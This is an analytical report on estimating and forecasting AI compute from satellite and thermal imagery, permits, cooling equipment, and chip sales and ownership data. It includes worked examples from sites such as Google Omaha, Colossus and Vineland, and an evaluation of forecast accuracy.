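The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of data centre construction in their usual order: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Analysts can date all of these from images except commissioning, which happens mostly indoors.

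Cleared land is good evidence that a project will go ahead. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that developers had cancelled only one project, a 150-megawatt solar farm, out of 136 gigawatts of projects with cleared land. SynMax sells satellite and drone monitoring of energy sites. This record is far better than that of the Texas grid queue, but the sample seems to consist largely of power projects, and developers may yet cancel some of the recent ones.

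Cleared land is much less useful for predicting when a site will open. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a timeline of one campus in Nebraska, dates the start of clearing to November 2021 and the opening of the first building to April 2024, more than two years later. Two more cleared plots at the site were still empty in May 2026.

A completed roof considerably narrows the range of likely opening dates. At Omaha, the first building opened about six months after its roof was finished, and the second after about eight. Both intervals are longer than the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes by default. This is weak evidence against the default, because Epoch AI also inferred the opening dates from images and may have placed them too late.

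A forecaster can use the same 150 days to check a promised opening date:

latest roof completion = promised opening − 150 days

In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman with 20 data halls. It said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed earth. Khazna also said the data centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025. For it to open even on 30 September, the last day of that quarter, the roof had to be complete by 3 May.

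An image from 3 April 2025 shows unfinished foundations. The building could not have had a roof one month later, so the image gave almost six months' warning of a missed date. But Khazna moved completion of the first phase to December 2026 in a press release on 21 April, only 18 days after the image was taken. Someone who relied on free archive images might have seen the image only after the press release.

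Khazna said in the same press release that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The roof was well advanced but apparently unfinished in mid-November. Adding 150 days to mid-November puts the earliest opening in mid-April 2026, which is consistent with the new December date. The images contradicted Khazna's claims about progress and its first opening date, but not its statement that construction had begun.

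### From cooling units to power

Almost all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling a site has is a guide to its power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The remaining steps are

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

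facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI uses the peak PUE because cooling needs the most power on the hottest days. Its defaults are 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

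If a site has 100 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, its cooling capacity is 200 megawatts. Dividing this by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 182 megawatts. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 255 megawatts for the whole facility.

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large at actual sites. It calls its estimates near-perfect in two cases where the cooling capacity was known. Where it had another reference, such as the number of chips, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. It also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that means a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside the range of 143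 to 280 megawatts.

The range from 77% to 118% probably understates the errors at new sites, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. Changes at a single site are easier to measure. If an owner with 100 chillers adds 50 identical ones, cooling capacity rises by half, whether each chiller removes 1 megawatt or 3.

The largest published error came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. This inflated the result because a cooling tower evaporates water, which removes much more heat per fan than blowing air over a coil.

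Dividing power by floor area is a quick check for this kind of mistake. Cleanview's *Omaha*, an entry in a commercial project tracker, lists Google's first building there at 303,126 square feet. Epoch AI puts the building's IT power at 79 megawatts. At the same density, 1.5 gigawatts would need about 5.8 million square feet. Newer buildings are often denser, but if the result is several times denser than anything already built, the analyst should re-examine the equipment.

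The method fails on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so the omissions are significant. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get denser. Until then, the substation, permits and company statements are better evidence of an Amazon site's power than its cooling equipment.

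### The Omaha calculation

Epoch AI's worked example, Google's Omaha campus, shows how easily two buildings can be mistaken for one. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. This seems to match the 212 megawatts in the permit.

The permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers with a total of 28 cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, so seven towers provide about 106 megawatts. The two estimates agree if Epoch AI's 210.5 megawatts also covers 14 towers. If it covers seven, the model overestimates cooling capacity by a factor of two. Epoch AI's page for the site supports the smaller figure, since the 79 megawatts of IT power it lists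 would not need 210 megawatts of cooling.

The table below starts from the permit and carries the calculation through for one building. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI uses

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI puts this factor at 1.14. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74.

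| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Seven towers, two cells each, 5,160 gallons a minute per cell | 106 MW |
| IT power | Cooling overhead of 1.1 | 96 MW |
| Facility power | Peak PUE of 1.2 | 115 MW |
| Chips | 400 watts per chip, combined overhead of 1.74 | 138,000 |
| Compute | 0.35 H100e per chip | 48,000 H100e |

The cooling overhead of 1.1 is an assumption, based on the true value being likely to lie between 1 and the peak PUE. The last two rows use round numbers for the power and performance of Google's older TPUs. The ratio of the two matters more than either value, because doubling both would halve the estimated number of chips but leave the estimated total compute unchanged.

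Epoch AI puts the first building at 79 megawatts and about 40,000 H100e, roughly a sixth less than this calculation. The difference may be because Google keeps a tower in reserve. With six towers running, the same steps give 82 megawatts. Cleanview lists the building at 87 megawatts but doesn't specify whether that is IT power. All these figures are well within a factor of 1.4 of one another, so the images and the permit are consistent once the flow is divided between the two buildings.

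The permit file also gives a hint of future construction. In July 2026 the state proposed letting the owner add 24 more two-cell towers, according to *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment public notice issued under the name on the Omaha permits. At seven towers per building, that is enough for three buildings. Epoch AI forecasts only two more buildings after the third, which it thinks opened in June, but some of the towers may be for that third building.

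### What images can't show about chips

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because chip type, chip quantity and power use are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show chips, but replies that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

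Epoch AI's figures for Omaha show how much depends on chip type. Each of the five buildings has, or should have, about 79 megawatts of IT power.

| Omaha building | Opening | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 H100e |

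On the same power, the fifth building should have ten times the compute of the first, though the two may look nearly identical from above. An analyst who assumed that the third building had the same chips as the second would have missed more than half its compute. That error is larger than the usual one in estimating power.

To choose a chip type for a data centre, Epoch AI uses estimates of which chips the owner bought and assumes that they go into service a quarter after sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. This is reasonable, but the estimate then depends on sales data as well as the image. The method can also become circular, because Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips come from its analysis of xAI's data centres. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that is independent of its data-centre analysis.

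Heim and Pilz's objection is much weaker for power. xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis is a good check because the company later published figures in a stock-market filing. An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. The image-based estimate is 84% of that figure, or 95% of the company's 210 megawatts if that already covers all its computing equipment.

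The filing implied 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, compared with about 850 from the cooling equipment and 900 from the gas turbines. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI had the filing when it published the comparison, so this was not a blind test. The images could not have shown the chip count. The first cluster had 110,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each, or 278,000 H100e in total.

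At the original Colossus site, also in Memphis, the substations gave a narrower estimate of power than the cooling equipment did. Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to be much help. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image and given their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150, and the utility's statements support that figure. The Federation of American Scientists made this comparison after the utility had announced the extra power, so it shows that the inference is sound but not that anyone used it to predict the expansion.

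Images of the gas turbines were more revealing, because an estimate of on-site power based on the permits would have been too low. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

### Missing chillers

An owner can finish a building quickly and still lack cooling, as happened at Nebius's site in Vineland, New Jersey. In March 2025 the developer, DataOne, aimed to have 25 megawatts ready by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. It had never built a data centre in the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these targets with satellite images and company statements:

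| Date | Company target or statement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First delivery moves to August | Fast progress on the building shell |
| September 2025 | Full 50 MW building is nearly ready | Chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | First 25 MW delivered | First batch of chillers in place |
| 15 December 2025 | 100 MW due by year-end | Second batch still going in |

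The September image showed that half the building could not run yet, while an executive was promising to deliver all of it. Two weeks before the end of December, the site had cooling for about a quarter of the year-end target. SemiAnalysis estimated that the full 50 megawatts was ready in January or February 2026.

Missing chillers give fairly short warning. At Vineland, the first batch was installed on the roof in September, and the developer delivered that half of the building in about October. The second batch was still being installed in mid-December and was complete one or two months later. A building without chillers therefore probably won't open within a month, but the image can't show how long the delay could last.

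Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, took much longer. The company was converting a bitcoin mine into AI data centres for the cloud company CoreWeave, and had promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts across sites including Denton by the end of 2025. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips delayed the work. A satellite image from 29 October, nine weeks before the deadline, showed several Denton buildings with no chillers.

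According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, the Denton site had only 67 megawatts for CoreWeave at the end of 2025, 131 by early March 2026 and 262 by July. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results. SemiAnalysis sells such warnings and published this account afterwards, but Epoch AI's later figures, which draw partly on company statements, also show that most of the site opened in 2026.

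Neither case was a cancellation. Denton still had about 195 megawatts to bring online at the end of 2025, and all of it was running six months later. A forecaster who saw the bare roofs in October should have moved that capacity into 2026 but kept the same estimate of the site's eventual size.

### Heat and power-on

Chillers on a roof show that an owner can cool a building, but not that computers are running inside. Thermal cameras can help because working cooling units are warmer than idle ones. SynMax, which uses drones with thermal cameras, flew one over Vineland on 9 March 2026. The first 50-megawatt building had all its rooftop cooling units in place, but they were all cold. A second building was still a steel frame.

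This conflicts with the other published dates. SemiAnalysis had counted the first 25 megawatts as energised since about October, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* puts the start of the full 50 megawatts in early 2026. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate, so its date is not independent confirmation. Its first sharp image of the completed cooling equipment, from April, shows about 30 chillers but not whether they were running.

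The developer may have delivered the building to Nebius before Nebius had its servers working, or the servers may have been running in March but had little to do on the day of the flight. SynMax has a commercial reason to favour thermal evidence, and a single flight isn't conclusive. Still, the drone flight provides the only direct evidence of activity on a particular day. The safest conclusion is that the building had its cooling by 9 March but was producing very little heat. Epoch AI credits the building with 57,000 H100e, so counting it as running from the day the chillers were ready could have added that compute too early.

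The sun can make roofs and idle machines look warm in a thermal image. When SynMax flew over Fairwater near midday on 20 August 2026, some of the cooling equipment at one hall was warm and some was closer to air temperature. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) interprets this as partial or increasing load. SynMax relied on temperature differences within the equipment, such as warm coils next to cooler fans, which sunlight alone would be unlikely to cause.

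The neighbouring hall showed no strong heat signal, but its cooling units are on the sides of the building, where an overhead camera can't see them properly. Microsoft had already declared the whole first facility operational. A cold image is good evidence of inactivity only if the camera has a clear view of the cooling equipment, as it did at Vineland.

These flights usually confirm an opening after it has happened. Microsoft said in June that it had started up Fairwater's equipment in April, four months before the flight. At Galaxy Digital's Helios site in Texas, the first hall came online in early July, and the drone found it running on 31 July, according to SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026). The Fairwater flight was still useful for correcting a commercial database that listed both halls as under construction. Because SynMax schedules only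 one or two flights a week, it can visit at most about 100 sites a year, or fewer if it revisits some.

Thermal satellites could cover many more data centres. The British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to tell a warm bank of chillers from a cold one. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images often reveal a data centre starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. That would still be far less warning than the months that a roof gives. Thick cloud also blocks thermal infrared, as it does visible light, although SatVu advertises monitoring regardless of weather.

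Heat is also poor evidence of what the computers are doing. SynMax treated warm cooling equipment at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as proof that AI was running on Nvidia GB200 chips. Other servers using the same power would produce the same heat, so SynMax must have learned the chip type from another source. A thermal image would have been more useful for working out when the site began operating. The developer, Crusoe, reported that the first two buildings began operating on 30 September 2025, while an industry database gives the date as 31 July. A clear image from August could have shown whether the buildings' 240 megawatts were already in use.

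## Counting the chips already sold and in use

Analysts can estimate the world's AI compute by counting the chips that designers have sold, then dividing the total among owners and countries. This count includes chips at undiscovered sites, which are missed when analysts check data centres one at a time with satellite and thermal images and add up the results. The count usually comes too late to give warning, but it provides the starting level for a forecast, and comparing it with the known sites is the only way to estimate how much of the world's compute a site database covers.

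### From Nvidia's revenue to chips

Nvidia sells more AI compute than any other company and publishes the most useful accounts. Epoch AI estimates its unit sales for each quarter with

chips of one type = compute revenue × hardware share × that type's share of sales ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its data-centre compute revenue separately from networking and gaming. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It takes the split between chip types mostly from managers' comments on earnings calls. For the quarter to April 2025, for example, Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue.

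Suppose Nvidia reports $40 billion of compute revenue, 97% of it from hardware, and Blackwell accounts for 70% of the hardware revenue, or about $27.2 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200, the main early Blackwell chip, at $33,000 to $42,000 in its usual rack form. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives between 650,000 and 820,000 chips.

The average price is hard to estimate because Nvidia negotiates with large buyers and sells some chips inside complete servers. An eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than its chips alone, according to one breakdown, and part of the extra counts as compute revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this. As with TSMC's wafers, the assumed price also has to rise when actual prices do.

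### The check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped outside China through October. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so the 6 million GPUs are 3 million chips. The last row below counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
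|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the chip count, but not in compute, because the missing chips are the more powerful ones.

Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but this would explain less than half of the Blackwell shortfall of 460,000 chips. At $28,000 each, the 300,000 surplus Hopper chips represent $8.4 billion, the revenue from about 210,000 Blackwell chips at $40,000 each. Epoch AI's Blackwell price estimates are therefore probably too high as well, unless Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed.

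The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), fixing a bug in the price code in January pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. The 15% error for Blackwell is a better guide to how the method performs on a new product.

Huang's revenue figure suggests some uncertainty even for Hopper. He said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's split attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which at that price would be about 5 million chips. Rounding and server parts could both contribute to the difference.

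### The other chipmakers

| Chipmaker | Main evidence | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue and a model of chip costs | One revision raised estimated compute by 36% |
| AMD | Assumed share of data-centre revenue | AI chips' share was anywhere from 25% to 40% in one quarter of 2025 |
| Amazon | One company statement, plus analysts' estimates | First estimate was about 80% too high |
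| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | Figures for 2025 run from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Published performance figures vary |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database describes its Nvidia estimates as the most certain and its Amazon estimates as the least. Most of its 90% intervals for a single chip type in a single quarter have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

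Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, by guessing what share of them were in two large data centres that hold about a million. In February 2026 Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The difference of 1.1 million chips is about 730,000 H100e, which is very large for Amazon but less than 4% of the world total. Amazon's statement doesn't cover Trainium3, the next generation, so Epoch AI's more recent figures for Amazon are still weak.

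Estimates of Google's computing power depend heavily on which TPUs it bought. Epoch AI's January 2026 revision assumed a faster switch to newer TPUs and lower profit margins for Broadcom, which raised the estimated number of chips by only 5% but their total compute by 36%.

The Chinese chip designer Cambricon gives units sold in its annual report, from which Epoch AI derives a figure of about 110,000 AI chips for 2025. At 0.26 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, they come to about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's, and those of several start-ups, which it thinks together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

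### The total, its growth and retirements

The cumulative total was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that quarterly additions are doubling every nine months. If the stock has grown at the same pace, it reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. An older Epoch AI page puts growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023 and is too high for a current forecast.

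The October growth estimate used Nvidia's accounts only up to July, so it would have missed a fall in sales that began in August, even though the unsold chips would have been due to start running in November. The quarterly figures also blur turning points. To convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. If sales stopped in the last month of a fiscal quarter, the data would show a one-third fall spread over all three months.

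None of these totals subtracts failed or retired chips, but the error is still small. The 2022 and 2023 quarters in Epoch AI's table add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by September 2026, the 40 million total would be only 4% too high. If 5% of the fleet failed each year and nobody repaired the chips, the total would be about 5% too high.

Retirements would matter much more if sales growth slowed. The share of the stock that is more than three years old is

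1 ÷ (annual growth factor)³

If the total compute of all chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old account for 6% of it. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, their share would eventually reach 30%, and the assumed lifespan of a chip would become one of the most important inputs to an estimate of compute in use. An Epoch AI analysis found that older Nvidia generations tend to fall below half of cumulative compute about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because newer chips outnumber and outperform them, so the old ones may still be running.

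### Owners, users and countries

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses chip sellers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to work out how the chips are divided among buyers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total by the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Anyone watching for a change in supply can therefore track most of these chips by following the five companies' accounts and building sites.

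Each chip should have one owner, so the owners' holdings should add up to total sales. Comparing the two helps catch mistakes such as double counting. Until April 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data.

The owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

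| Lab | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest, probably because most of its chips are at two well-studied sites in Memphis. The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts that capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI received the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold several months earlier. This assumption is reasonable for a large customer, but it would underestimate OpenAI's compute if the company got new chips before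 other buyers did.

A lab can gain compute without adding to the world's supply. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal transferred the use of that compute from xAI to Anthropic but left the world total unchanged.

Customs records also help show where the chips went. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 chips. A count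 based only on Malaysia's export records would place most of those servers in Malaysia.

### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, so its totals include some that are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if deployment takes one quarter, as Epoch AI usually assumes, or 12 million if it takes two.

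The evidence on the delay is mixed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year the time had fallen to "within weeks". But Amazon was later storing racks in warehouses because it lacked power for them. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, well before a cloud company receives them.

The choice of delay can change conclusions about who has the compute. Together, the five labs in the table used about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the running total with a one-quarter delay but 51% with a two-quarter delay.

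If sales grow steadily, the share of chips running is

1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(delay in years)

With 2.5-fold growth and a one-quarter delay, this gives 80%, so a fifth of all the compute ever sold should be waiting for installation even when nothing is wrong. That is 4 million H100e when 20 million have been sold, and 8 million when 40 million have. Because the number of idle chips doubles every nine months along with sales, a record number of them would not be a warning unless the idle share had also risen without faster growth in sales.

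### When chips and known sites don't match

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the data centres it tracks held 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. For every 100 H100e at the tracked sites, there are therefore about 117 elsewhere, with a range of 27 to 233. That range is too wide for anyone to detect a warehouse full of chips by subtracting the tracked total from the world total.

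Much of the gap between chips sold and chips at known sites has known causes. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. If the gap widens, owners may be holding unused chips, new sites may have gone unnoticed, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

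| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused stock | The owner's finished halls lack power or cooling | Users report as much new capacity as the chips would supply |
| Unseen sites | Users or utilities report more power than the known sites have | Searches of permits and images find nothing new |
| Estimation error | The gap belongs to one chipmaker, or appeared when an assumption changed | A company's own count agrees with the estimate |

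The Trainium2 revision shows how estimation error can look like missing chips. Epoch AI's early estimate was 2.5 million chips, but the two known sites held only about 1 million, which left 1.5 million unaccounted for. An analyst could have searched for secret data centres or full warehouses to explain the gap. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million reduced it to about 400,000, so nearly three-quarters of the original gap came from the overestimate.

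Investigating one owner is easier than investigating the whole world. Suppose a company has bought an estimated 500,000 H100e and its known sites hold 300,000. With normal installation times, about 100,000 of the rest are not yet in service, which leaves 100,000 unexplained. If the purchase estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true figure is between 333,000 and 750,000, so the unexplained 100,000 means very little. If the unexplained number grew to 300,000 over two quarters while the method stayed the same, it would be worth investigating, because a constant percentage error in the estimate would grow only as fast as the purchases.

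Discovering sites late can also create false changes in the data. If Epoch AI finds a site in December that opened in April, its coverage rises in December although no chips have moved. The analyst should backdate the site to April before looking for a trend.

The comparison can also be used to check the site estimates. If an owner's buildings appear to hold more compute than all the chips it has bought or houses for tenants could provide, the site estimate is probably too high, or the analyst has assumed the chips are newer than they are.

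### Telemetry, location checks and official surveys

Operators know which of their chips are on because their servers continuously send telemetry (data on power, temperature and workload) to monitoring software. Outsiders get only occasional totals, such as OpenAI's published power capacity for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI describes as the only such disclosure by a leading lab. Even a direct count can be ambiguous. When Amazon said its Trainium2 chips had "landed", it could have meant that they were running or only that they had arrived.

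In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor power use, utilisation and faults across all their GPUs. Reuters reported the same month that Nvidia had built a way to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much less informative because network congestion also causes delays. Any reply shows that the chip has power, but a customer who wants to avoid monitoring could choose not to install the software.

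As introduced by US Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The requirement was aimed at smuggling, and most AI compute is in the United States, so it would not have produced a count of the world's running chips.

Official energy surveys cover more sites but arrive late. A 2024 European Union regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power demand to report their energy use each year by 15 May. On average, the reported energy was used more than ten months before that deadline. The public sees totals by country instead of figures for each site, and the reports don't separate the energy used by AI chips from that used by ordinary servers.

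Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. It modelled this figure largely from equipment shipments, so the figure is not an independent check on a count of chips sold.

### Rental prices

Cloud companies quote prices per GPU-hour, so rental prices are one of the few signs of scarcity that an outsider can see on the same day. These prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI. Supply was still growing quickly, so the likely cause was rising demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were signing large contracts for more compute.

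A price rise shows that compute is scarce, but not that supply has fallen. It is stronger evidence of a supply problem if shipments or site openings slow at the same time. Prices can also help explain why chips are idle. Rental prices should stay high if chips are in storage because data centres lack power, but fall if customers no longer want the chips.

Quoted prices can differ a lot from what the largest customers pay under long contracts. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e that year, OpenAI paid about $2 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's deal with xAI costs up to $15 billion a year, which would be $5.70 per H100e-hour if it covered only Colossus 1. But the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, and if that part were as large as Colossus 1, the price would be half as high.

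## How accurate the warnings have been

Much of the public evidence on how well these signals work comes from companies that sell forecasts. SemiAnalysis, for example, has described several data centre delays that it spotted early. Without a full list of its predictions, outsiders can't tell how many of its predicted delays never happened.

### How to score a warning

Scoring starts with a vintage, a copy of the forecasts saved on a given date, because databases overwrite old entries. If a developer moves an opening from June to December and the database replaces the date, a building that opens in December appears to have opened on time.

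The event also needs an exact definition. "Late" could mean a day after the promised date or three months after it. "Online" could mean that the builders have finished, that the racks have power or that a customer is paying for them.

The scorer then compares the predictions with what happened. A hit is a predicted delay that occurred, a false alarm is a predicted delay that didn't, and a miss is a delay that the forecast failed to predict. Two ratios summarise the result:

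precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Precision and recall both need a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule that uses no images or other evidence about individual projects. If 90% of projects are late, calling every project late gives 90% precision and 100% recall.

Forecasts that give probabilities need a different measure, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the delay happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of a delay scores 0.04 if the project is late and 0.64 if it is on time. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score below that to add anything.

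### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* is the most detailed public test. On 8 September 2025, a database run by SynMax's partner, IIR Energy, listed 168 data-centre projects, totalling 11 gigawatts, that were due online by 30 June 2026. SynMax had used satellite images and the speed of past projects to predict an earliest, a median and a latest date for each one. About half of the capacity, 5.5 gigawatts, came online on time.

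| Promised date | Projects | Capacity | Late, by project | Late, by capacity | Average shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 92% | 99% | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 79% | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66% | 69% | 192 days |

A promised date earlier than SynMax's earliest date was a reliable warning of delay. Of the 12 projects with this warning, 11 were late and one, a 30-megawatt site, opened on time. If each project had an even chance of being late, at least 11 of the 12 would be late only about once in 300 tries. But the warning covered only 2.2 of the 5.5 gigawatts that were late, a recall of 40%.

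Using the median date instead catches nearly all the delays but produces more false alarms. The table below treats every project promised before the median date as a predicted delay. The figures for the other projects are approximate because they come from subtracting SynMax's rounded totals.

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised before the median date | 5.2 GW | 2.3 GW | 7.5 GW |
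| All other projects | 0.3 GW | 3.2 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Total | 5.5 GW | 5.5 GW | 11 GW |

SynMax's warnings had a precision of 69%, compared with 50% for calling every project late, and a recall of about 95%. The forecasts were better at identifying projects that would open on time, because about 91% of the capacity that SynMax did not flag opened on schedule. Rounding in the 11-gigawatt total means the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Even at the low end, this share would be more useful than the 69% precision to a buyer of computing power who needs a site to open on time.

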